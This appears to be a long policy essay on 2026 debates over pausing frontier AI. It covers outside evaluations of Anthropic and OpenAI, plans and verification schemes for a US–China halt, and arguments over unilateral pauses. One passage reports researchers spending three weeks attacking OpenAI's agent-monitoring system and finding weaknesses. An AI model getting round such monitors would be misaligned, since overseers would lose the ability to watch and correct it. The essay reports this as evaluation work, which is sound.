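METR's work on Anthropic's AI research, a separate project that began before the embedded scheme, shows how much an outside check can achieve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free in its analysis.

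In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is a threshold in the company's own policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this public report with a private version that METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

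The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is itself a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. An outsider would not have reached that conclusion from Anthropic or from the public version of its report.

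METR published this on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models. A warning this late can embarrass a company or improve its next report, but it cannot stop the training run that crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's heavy redactions in November were a change from earlier practice. Early in the year, METR ran an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* mentions few important redactions. Disputes over redactions will probably become more common, because the same facts are increasingly valuable to competitors and to anyone judging whether a company should stop.

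Anthropic's own reports have also disclosed failures. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company found an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that should catch dangerous requests. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and became less sure of its estimate for automated research because its best tests had become too easy for its models. Admitting this counts in the company's favour, but a safeguard on which a scaling policy relied had failed for almost a year while the company believed it was working.

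Outside review can correct such reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's previous risk report and expected the company to revise the public version along the lines discussed. But outside reviewers must be invited. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi) that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of its directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report and had not.

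Investigators had a harder time at OpenAI. After the July attack, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days there. According to Reuters, the work took six days over three visits, and OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The researchers praised the access they eventually received and stood by their findings. But they disclosed that they had weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced what they wrote and removed.

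Companies can shut evaluators out, which gives evaluators a reason to go easy on them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Still, METR's reports contain much that the companies would not have chosen to publish. In October METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and had found several new weaknesses.

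Rivals might be stricter reviewers. Musk has suggested that competitors review each other's models for a week or two, since each has an incentive to keep the others honest. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in August 2025, when each ran its own tests on the other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic judged two of OpenAI's reasoning models to be as well aligned as its own or better, and found some worrying behaviour in others. But neither company tested the other's unreleased models, which a pause would have to cover.

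### Whether the rules did the work

Apart from OpenAI's partial stop of 7 August, the stops of 2026 do not show that scaling policies work, because no published threshold is known to have required them. OpenAI's longer pauses followed incidents. Amodei described the November delay as a way for Anthropic to hold itself to a higher standard, and reports of the company's February policy do not suggest that it required a delay.

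The record shows that companies under heavy competition will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety, which some pause advocates doubted. But it doesn't show whether a company would stop whatever it had to give up, or only when it would lose little. If a company of the second kind would accept delays of up to two months, for example, a six-week delay is no evidence of which kind a company is. Holding back Mythos from February to June is better evidence because it lasted longer, though a company that keeps a model off the market can still use it in its own research.

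Self-interest could also explain many of these decisions. Zuckerberg argues that companies face "significant liability" for harm, and after the July attack both companies needed to reassure customers and regulators. This pressure works well against break-ins and failed products, but it protects less well against a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue, or against a risk that looks small on any given day and that rivals are taking anyway.

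A company's goodwill can also fade. Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November, having warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Even if Amodei is as careful as he says, a commitment that depends on him can last only as long as he controls the company. He partly agrees, writing that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants a law for that reason.

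A law would not remove the problem of verification. Mowshowitz suspects that an unwilling company could game required risk reports without much difficulty. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept its separate scaling policy, which shows that a company can give regulators one document and follow another.

The companies' safety policies have been most useful for making them test their models and publish the results. METR could say that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold only because the policies had set one. The policies have been less reliable for making companies stop, particularly since Anthropic made its pledge to stop depend on its lead over competitors.

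### What would move each side

ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in November that the company would soon report its status under its scaling policy. If Anthropic says it has crossed the policy's threshold and then holds back work until it has the required safeguards, incrementalists will have a much better example of a company keeping its commitments than any they have now. If it raises or redefines the threshold, they should put less weight on voluntary rules.

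Pause advocates would have reason to reconsider if a company stopped because of a published threshold and stayed stopped after losing its lead to a rival as a result, with outside evaluators confirming that it had. As a smaller, earlier test, Anthropic, which already works with outside evaluators, could let METR check which of its computing jobs use a new model during the 14-day wait and publish the findings. Tech Trenches complains that nobody appears to be checking this.

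Incrementalists should worry more if a company ends a pause early because a rival has launched a better model, or if evaluators say that a company is removing evidence for commercial reasons while claiming it is for security. Elmore would object to companies deciding when to stop even if they always decided well.

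## Whether governments would agree to a halt and could enforce it

Company promises bind only the companies that make them, so a halt that covered everyone would need governments. Voters and politicians would have to want it, the United States and China would both have to accept it, and each would have to be able to catch the other cheating. If each of these three steps had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of a halt would be one in eight. Progress on one step can help with another, because a government takes less risk by signing if it can check what its rival does. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) likewise argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it.

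### What the public wants

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

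CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which puts the average voter closer to Amodei than to MIRI. In an October survey by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of hacking and 65% a high risk of many lost jobs. About two-thirds also opposed building new data centres, so voters might support limits on computing power for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence.

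People who tell pollsters they worry about AI might still reject a halt because of its cost. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) estimates that a pause would cut the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 27.8%. The blogger made the estimate partly to predict the strength of political opposition, and admits that it depends on some fairly arbitrary assumptions. Even a fall half as large would hurt millions of people who think AI is moving too fast. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that this cost is growing exponentially and that within a few years a halt will probably be politically impossible, however dangerous AI has become.

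### What politicians have done

IFP, a Washington think tank, counts over 1,300 signatories to the July letter from AI company employees, but President Trump has refused to slow AI down. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he told reporters in September that the United States was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He has also called warnings about AI a hoax.

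On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and none of those measures would require a company to slow down. Nvidia, whose most profitable products a halt might ban, also signed. Huamani reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said two weeks before the signing that "we don't need any new laws".

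The politics could still change. Only 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll, and 39% trusted neither party on it, so neither has yet claimed the issue. Like MIRI, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says political will could change dramatically, and notes that governments have often made efforts on the necessary scale when they wanted to. It is still fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, and more so about international restraint.

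### Whether the United States and China would both accept it

Trump's main objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. China's government also dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that confrontation and malicious competition would serve nobody's interests.

This is weak evidence of how China would respond to an offer of a mutual halt. Amodei's September essay warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and he wanted to keep export controls on China, so Beijing was reacting to a plan meant to keep China behind. Some Chinese observers also distrust Anthropic. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares days before it called for a slowdown in June.

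On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". IFP wants the two governments to use the talks to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify an agreement.

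The United States and China have some experience of discussing AI. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre, and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on the subject since 2019. In November 2024 the two governments reached an agreement on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on it with official talks about military AI. But that agreement required neither country to give up much that it wanted, whereas a halt would require both to give up what each considers the key to future power.

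The United States and China would have different reasons for refusing. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its technological lead under their draft. China might object that the draft would preserve that lead, because China could not match the best American models without large new training runs. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which might help if China trusted the United States to keep providing it.

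The size of the lead determines how long the United States could wait for a deal. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of an AI agreement, also starts with a six-month gap, but in it China takes twelve months to catch up. In the model, a follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leading country, and this source gradually disappears as the gap narrows. Both periods are short for treaty negotiations, which is a difficulty for Lifland's plan to pause first and negotiate afterwards.

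Scher and colleagues think that without global enforcement, a deal between the two countries would fail within a couple of years, when the next closest country caught up. They expect the two powers to bring most others in, by pressure if necessary. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. Gan points out that a large shared stake makes cooperation easier, as does the small number of countries whose agreement is essential.

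### Three plans for enforcing a halt

MIRI's technical governance team, the AI Futures Project, and the Berkeley academics Fithian and Holliday with their colleagues have each described how a halt could work.

| Plan | What would stop | How states would check | Intended length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training runs above 10^24 operations, and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable | Tracking chips, inspecting data centres, interviewing researchers | Until researchers have a record of solving alignment problems, perhaps decades |
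| The "hardwired pause" | Production of chips that can train frontier models | Controlling the chip supply chain and taking a census of existing chips | About ten years |
| Plan A | Frontier development once AI reaches the level of top human experts | Declaring computing power, counting chips, auditing data centres, opening up research | 2035 to 2040, by Gan's account |

Under MIRI's draft agreement, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. The largest cluster allowed outside a monitored facility, 16 top-end chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips until engineers could build reliable monitoring into them. A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement. Countries that broke it would first face sanctions, and other governments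 could eventually disrupt their projects.

Inspectors would need to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an old one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips training a model together have to keep sharing their results, while chips answering separate users' questions do not, so inspectors could restrict the connections between chips to hinder training. The paper warns that this may stop working if developers learn to train a model across poorly connected groups of chips.

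The hardwired pause would avoid some of this monitoring by changing the chips. Nautilus' interview with Fithian and Holliday describes inference-only chips that restrict the operations training needs and could be set up to run only approved models. Manufacturers can even build a single model into a chip. Such chips sell poorly now because new models quickly make them obsolete, but a pause would remove that problem. Fithian and Holliday propose their plan only if both superpowers want to pause, provided each can check on the other.

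Plan A begins with a deal in 2029. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and in its scenario superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. The pause lasts longer by Gan's dates than the couple of years that Semafor reported. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched. If the deal broke down, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each rival could destroy the computing power built since the deal, either with remote kill switches or because the data centres stood in third countries. America might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where destroying a data centre would be less likely to start a world war.

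### Secret facilities

Fithian told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips, in a data centre larger than New York's Central Park. Anyone trying to train a more capable model in secret would have to hide an operation of that scale while pretending to use the chips for other work.

According to Luisa Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1% might still matter, because if the world had 20 million top-end chips, it would amount to 200,000, twice as many as trained Astra. Those chips could train a frontier model if they were all in a single military base, but they would pose little threat for now if they were spread among thousands of small owners.

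In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate, worries about military sites in particular. Governments might refuse to let a rival's inspectors into them, and might stockpile chips if they expected a ban. His colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run facilities probably did not exist yet, which is a reason to act before anyone builds one.

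According to Fithian, China as a whole has less computing hardware than OpenAI. Chinese cheating is therefore easier to prevent than American cheating, because a secret project would need a large share of China's hardware but a much smaller share of America's. This gives China at least as much reason as the United States to insist on inspections.

### Chips that already exist

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few factories make them. Even ASML, the sole supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines, depends on a single German firm for its mirrors. China has come closest to building a full supply chain of its own but still needs some components from abroad.

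Existing chips have left the factory, and some have been smuggled. Fithian expects governments to find most of them through tax records, since businesses pay less tax when they report expensive equipment. Those records would not reveal smuggled chips or chips that a government hides. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, he, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen accept that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census of chips.

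MIRI's plan leaves existing chips running, so a country could openly leave the agreement and resume training quickly, as Scher and colleagues admit. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might force such a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but nobody could use the chips in the meantime. The hardwired pause is a compromise that gradually replaces the old chips with inference-only ones, but it is most vulnerable in its first years, before the replacements arrive. Plan A's kill switches would cover computing power built after the deal, so if the deal broke down, both countries would be left with the computing power they had before it.

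### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress threatens all three plans because it keeps reducing the number of chips needed to cheat. Scher and colleagues use the historical estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that rate held through a ten-year pause, the requirement would fall about 59,000-fold, and a training run that took 100,000 chips at the start would take two at the end. At the highest estimate that Peter Barnett cites, sixtyfold a year, the same drop would take less than three years.

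Progress would probably slow if companies could no longer run large experiments. If it continued at half the historical pace, the run would still need about 400 chips after ten years. At MIRI's 2025 prices, those chips would cost about $13 million, which a government or a rich company could easily afford. Governments would then have to look for clusters the size of a small office.

MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training, partly because a single invention can undo years of planning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for governments to interview. But if AI systems can do the research, interviews will miss much of it.

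Inference-only chips would not fully solve this problem. AI systems could not train their successors on them, but approved models could still work on better algorithms for somebody with a hidden cluster. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge that cheating could become easier to hide as training algorithms grow more efficient, and say the length of the pause depends partly on how fast this happens. *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every plan may have a breakdown point, a training run size below which governments can no longer enforce the rules.

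### How long an agreement could last

Gan models when a government would stop finding an agreement worthwhile. Suppose both countries pause but keep building data centres, so that computing power doubles every six months. The longer the pause lasted, the faster a country that cheated would catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time its rival would have to respond. The rival could compensate by spending more on monitoring, until monitoring cost more than the agreement was worth.

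In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, and under six months if it cheated two years later. The agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. If both countries carry out safety research that the other can verify, it lasts 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. If monitoring costs twice as much as assumed, the agreement is not worthwhile even at the start.

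Plan A needs 60 months, far more than any of these. But Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, and they depend on guesses about how much each country values winning. The finding that a pause gets harder to keep if data centres keep growing is more useful. A plan that also stopped companies from making training-capable chips would remove most of that growth, so Plan A's inspections and the hardwired pause might work better together.

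Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that any amount of monitoring would be enough. Inspectors can show that a country has broken a rule, but they cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the agreement when its leaders or relative power change. Friedman also notes that, by the project's own assessment, many of the verification systems Plan A needs do not exist yet. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the initial hardware at only a few billion dollars, so money should not be the main obstacle.

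### Limiting recursive self-improvement

Some people want governments to restrict only the use of AI to build better AI. Lifland and colleagues' simplest suggestion is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. Governments could require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models.

IFP recommends weaker measures that would prepare for stricter ones. Companies would share information about how far they have automated their research. At least one large company might not oppose this, since OpenAI, according to Huamani, has supported shared ways of measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. Congress would pass laws on incident reporting and whistleblower protection. IFP also wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models.

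A rule restricting AI self-improvement is politically easier than a general halt because it leaves current products alone and targets the process that alarmed company employees. But compliance is harder to check. Inspectors could find an illegal training run by counting chips, but to find illegal research they would have to see what a company's models were working on. Where researchers use AI mostly as an assistant, as at Anthropic, the law would also have to say how much help is too much. Evaluators inside American companies might be able to make these checks, but the United States and China would be unlikely to give each other's inspectors the same access to their laboratories.

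People who fear a sudden acceleration might consider such a rule enough. MIRI would not, because human researchers could still reach superintelligence more slowly.

### Past agreements

| Precedent | What worked or failed | Where the comparison with AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| American and Soviet limits on nuclear weapons | Satellites could count missile silos and submarines | Nobody can count copies of a model from space |
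| The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Nearly every country joined and phased them out | Manufacturers had substitutes, while nothing yet replaces general-purpose AI |
| The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 | The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its programme | The treaty had no inspectors, and bioweapons laboratories need no scarce chips |
| The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research | Scientists stopped voluntarily and resumed under safety rules | Few of them had companies or armies depending on the work |
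| The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | Inspectors monitored Iran's nuclear sites, but the United States left in 2018 | Iran was a weaker country under sanctions, and China is a superpower |

The nuclear comparison fits chips better than models. Frontier chips, like weapons-grade uranium, are expensive and hard to make. A government can dismantle a warhead while its rival watches, but it cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Peter Barnett notes that the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. This is a strong argument for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model.

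The Soviet biological programme is the most worrying precedent for MIRI's research restrictions, because small teams could hide their work. It is less worrying for limits on training runs, as long as those runs remain large. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because a country that opens itself to inspection may reveal secrets that weaken it. American AI companies have some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world, and inspectors from a rival power would make the problem worse.

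*AI Breakout Time* borrows an idea from the Iran nuclear deal, which limited Iran's programme so that making enough material for a bomb would take long enough for other countries to react. An AI agreement could similarly limit computing power so that anyone who cheated would need many months to pull ahead. The essay argues that the Iran deal collapsed for political reasons largely unrelated to this design. That supports the design, but an AI agreement would also have to survive elections and changes of leader, and for several times as long as the Iran deal.

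### Whether pessimism makes itself true

Suppose ten influential organisations would like a halt, but each will campaign for one only if it thinks the chance of success is above 20%. The chance is 30% if all ten campaign and 2% if none does. A shared forecast of 30% would therefore be accurate, because all ten would campaign, and so would a shared forecast of 2%, because none would.

Governments can get stuck in the same way. In Gan's model, two countries that are racing have no reason to stop alone, though they may have no reason to restart if both pause. The outcome depends partly on what each expects the other to do. Trump says America must not slow down because China would catch up. If Chinese leaders believe him, they have less reason to offer a pause, and their failure to offer one reinforces his view.

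People who call a halt infeasible bear some responsibility for the outcome, especially if they are influential. When Amodei writes that a pause is infeasible, he is predicting what governments that ask him for advice will do. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part of the hardwired pause, though he told Nautilus that it could change within months if AI caused more disruption. If it does, experts who spent those months telling politicians that nothing could be done will have left them without a plan.

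A sceptic can reply that the pessimism may be correct. Trump and Xi probably pay little attention to forecasts from the AI safety movement, and campaigners who exaggerate the chance of a treaty may divert people from work that would have helped. Forecasters should give a low probability if the evidence supports one. The AI Futures Project avoids part of this problem by publishing a plan it recommends without claiming that governments will probably adopt it. Incrementalists could likewise say that they would support a verified halt, and separately estimate how likely one is.

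### What would move each side

Feasibility is a crux for people such as Karnofsky and Alexander, who would like a coordinated pause but doubt they can get one. It matters less to Amodei, who considers a pause undesirable even if it were feasible, and to MIRI, which would keep asking for a halt even if one were unlikely.

Doubters would have good reason to reconsider if the new dialogue led the United States and China to declare their computing power to each other, or to let inspectors count chips in one data centre each. An easier test would not need China. Two friendly governments could hide a large training run in a working data centre and see whether inspectors found it. If inspectors repeatedly found such runs, that would weaken the claim that nobody can enforce a halt, but repeated failure would count against all three plans.

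Pause advocates should lose confidence that a halt could be enforced if a developer trained something close to a frontier model on a thousand chips, since that many would be easy to hide, or if intelligence agencies discovered a large secret facility. They should also reconsider if a deadly AI disaster made governments speed up, since many of them expect a disaster to make governments slow down.

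Peter Barnett gives a reason not to wait for these answers. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the power to restrain AI. He considers four of them reversible, including three political ones, such as states refusing inspections. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model. A government that changed its mind about a treaty could not undo the advances that had made models cheaper to train. An incrementalist who thinks a halt is not achievable today could therefore still support tracking chips now.

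## Whether safety-minded companies and researchers should stop or stay

Until governments agree on a halt, people who think frontier AI could kill everyone have to decide for themselves whether to help build it. In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* started an argument about this among people who mostly want a worldwide pause.

Alexander had defended that pause in the spring. The supporter in Astral Codex Ten's March dialogue wants America and China to agree in advance on a red line that would start the pause and on the control measures they would need to see before ending it. By autumn, Alexander was arguing with people on his own side who, as he saw it, wanted careful companies to stop even if others did not.

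### What Alexander objects to

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alexander's definition of SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in the reply he published on 2 November. The strategy makes a demand of everyone who takes alignment seriously:

- A company should stop even if it expects its rivals to carry on.
- An employee should quit, whether they work on capabilities or on alignment, and even if they think their employer behaves better than its competitors.
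- A country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects other countries to keep racing.

Alexander complains that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". He uses "Plan A" for any attempt to get a global pause and "Plan C" for what people should do if there isn't one. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sets out the steps of Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026):

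1. The careful AI companies race ahead and widen their lead over the careless ones.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as they can.
4. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

Alexander prefers Plan A but expects it to fail, so he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C. Plan A needs public alarm, informed politicians and ways to verify an agreement, while Plan C needs companies whose leaders and staff care about alignment. If those people resign and Plan A then fails, the leading companies will be those that care least about it. He therefore wants people to campaign for a global pause while protecting Plan C as a fallback. Mowshowitz thinks this is Alexander's strongest point.

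Whether a SURA campaign improves the chance of survival depends on how good the fallback is. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if it happens, and the fallback has a 60% chance of working if it doesn't. The overall chance of survival is 63%. Now suppose the campaign raises the chance of a pause to 15%, but drives enough careful people out of the companies to cut the fallback's chance of success by a tenth, to 54%. Overall survival falls to about 59%. If the fallback had only a 20% chance of working to begin with, the same campaign would raise overall survival from 27% to about 29%. On these numbers, the campaign helps only if the fallback's initial chance of working is less than one in three.

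This explains why people who agree that a global pause would be best can disagree sharply about SURA. Alexander, who puts the overall probability of doom at 25%, has a lot to lose if the fallback gets worse, while someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky has very little to lose.

Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only for people who hold some combination of four beliefs. Mowshowitz answers each of them:

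| Belief that Alexander says SURA needs | Mowshowitz's answer |
|---|---|
| Alignment is very likely to fail, at least under Plan C | He is very uncertain, and finds the arguments good but not fully convincing |
| Racing to superintelligence in present conditions is wrong in itself, whatever the consequences | It seems so to him, though he accepts that consequences can sometimes outweigh this |
| Racing burns valuable time | Obviously true, but people can argue about how much time and what it is worth |
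| Resignations raise awareness and help to bring about a pause | Obviously true, and people can argue about how much |

Mowshowitz does not think SURA would necessarily be a bad idea even if all four beliefs were false. He also disputes Alexander's fear that the AI safety movement has reached a consensus in favour of it. He says that even the version that keeps some fallback is a minority position, and that few people hold the full version.

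His main disagreement is about scale. He accepts that SURA would wreck Plan C if everybody followed it, but doubts that a few more people following it would. If one of a company's hundred alignment researchers resigns and explains why, the company loses about 1% of its alignment research and newspapers may report the reasons. By the time the last of the hundred resigns, the resignation is no longer news and the company has no alignment research left. Alexander's argument is therefore much stronger against a movement-wide rule than against any one person's resignation.

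### When stopping alone helps

The same question arises for companies. Take the careful and careless companies from the earlier example, which have a 10% and a 40% chance, respectively, of causing a catastrophe if they build the first superintelligence. Suppose that they are equally likely to build it first if both continue, and that a 5% risk remains if both stop. The table gives the overall risk for each combination of choices.

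| | Careless company continues | Careless company stops |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company continues | 25% | 10% |
| Careful company stops | 40% | 5% |

If the careless company ignores what the careful one does, stopping alone raises the risk from 25% to 40%. If it copies the careful company, stopping cuts the risk to 5%. When the careful company cannot tell which will happen, stopping permanently is worthwhile only if the chance of being copied is above about 43%.

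The more a safety-minded company resembles its rivals, the less it risks by stopping alone. People who want it to keep racing therefore need to believe that it is much more careful than its rivals.

Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger who sides with Alexander, argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that the lead itself makes companies safer. Safety is expensive, because a company must pay for monitoring and accept delays when something looks risky. A company with a lead and some power over prices can afford this. If the leaders paused, he argues, the companies behind would catch up and take greater risks. Decker also believes that AI will have no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years, which makes an early pause look like a poor use of a lead. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.

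### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving, who used to do safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, answered Alexander on 3 November. Irving thinks Alexander attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause, and that Alexander admits this late in his essay. The better version that Irving describes has a way back:

- A leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its small-scale research on capabilities.
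- It moves the staff who did this work to alignment and to products, and does not dismiss them.
- It invites other companies and governments to help develop the definition of a pause, so that theirs and its own gradually become compatible.
- If the others do not stop, it resumes training.

Irving also sees a practical advantage in a company pausing alone, because it can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, whereas a coordinated pause needs a definition that suits every company.

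Suppose the careful company in the example pauses briefly and then resumes, losing some of its lead, so that its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to 45%. If the other company doesn't pause too, the risk rises only from 25% to 26.5%. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that the other company copies it is above about 7%, compared with 43% for a permanent stop.

The threat to resume may also make rivals more likely to follow. If the careful company promises to stay stopped whatever happens, its rival can take the lead just by continuing. If the company will resume unless its rival stops, the rival can keep it stopped by stopping too. But a rival that expects the pause to be short can keep working until it ends, particularly if it is behind and needs time to catch up.

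Irving's proposal resembles Lifland's plan for countries, in which America would stop first and resume if negotiations with China failed. Both avoid Alexander's complaint about having no plan if the race continues, but they still have a downside if nobody follows, and his worry about losing the lead applies to it.

A company could instead promise to stop if the others do. In the example, this never raises the risk, because the careful company keeps its lead until the rival has agreed. If the promise has a 5% chance of producing a joint stop, it lowers the risk to 24%. Irving's pause then lowers the risk more only if the chance of the rival copying it is above about 12%.

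Irving disputes the idea that a company would agree to a conditional promise more readily than to a pause. To keep a conditional promise, a company has to decide whether its rivals have really stopped and how they will respond to its own choices, and he argues that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence. Managers can carry out a unilateral pause without having to make these judgments about rivals.

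The record of conditional statements so far partly supports him. In Shapira's *Special Report*, an interviewer asks Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country paused. "I think so", he says, adding that the coordination needed is hard. When an OpenAI employee known as Roon later wrote that he would probably press a magic button for a coordinated slowdown, a policy lead at Google DeepMind replied with a mocking picture of a character pointing a rifle at someone in a Pause AI hat. Shapira complained that nobody could now tell whether Hassabis spoke for the company. Anthropic's June offer to slow down if every rival did the same has not led to a joint slowdown either.

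No company is known to have tried Irving's version. OpenAI's broad pause in September 2026 came close in scale, but OpenAI made resuming depend on its own safeguards, not on what its rivals did. Anthropic finished training another model in September or October, so one leading company's pause did not stop the other. That is weak evidence about Irving's proposal, since OpenAI does not seem to have asked anyone to join.

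Unilateral pauses had already drawn criticism in 2023, when a passage quoted in the comments under Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* called a halt by one company or country "not credible without assurances" and said it would favour the least responsible developers. Irving's pause deals with only part of this problem, because the company would still have to convince its rivals that it had really stopped. Embedded evaluators could help by confirming the pause from inside the company.

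### Whether careful companies would use their lead well

Plan C includes a conditional pause, since it depends on careful companies pausing at the right moment. They would have to recognise that superintelligence was near, agree on who counted as careful, trust each other to stop, and judge how far behind everyone else was. If Irving is right that companies do not act well on ambiguous evidence, this weakens Plan C as well as the conditional promises he criticises.

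Alexander reached his estimate of over 90% for a really good version of Plan C by reducing his 25% probability of doom by slightly more than half. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to think that one group could solve alignment with an expected lead of six to twelve months. The lead may be shorter, since Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

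Mowshowitz doubts several stages of the AI companies' plan. As he understands it, they would apply one ordinary engineering fix after another until an AI was good enough to take over alignment research. He thinks this might work but that the companies are probably not competent enough to do it. Even if they were, he sees no good plan for what people should do with an aligned superintelligence. In *The Curve Bends You*, an account of an October conference, he writes that the companies are terrified that progress is too fast for them to manage even the ordinary fixes.

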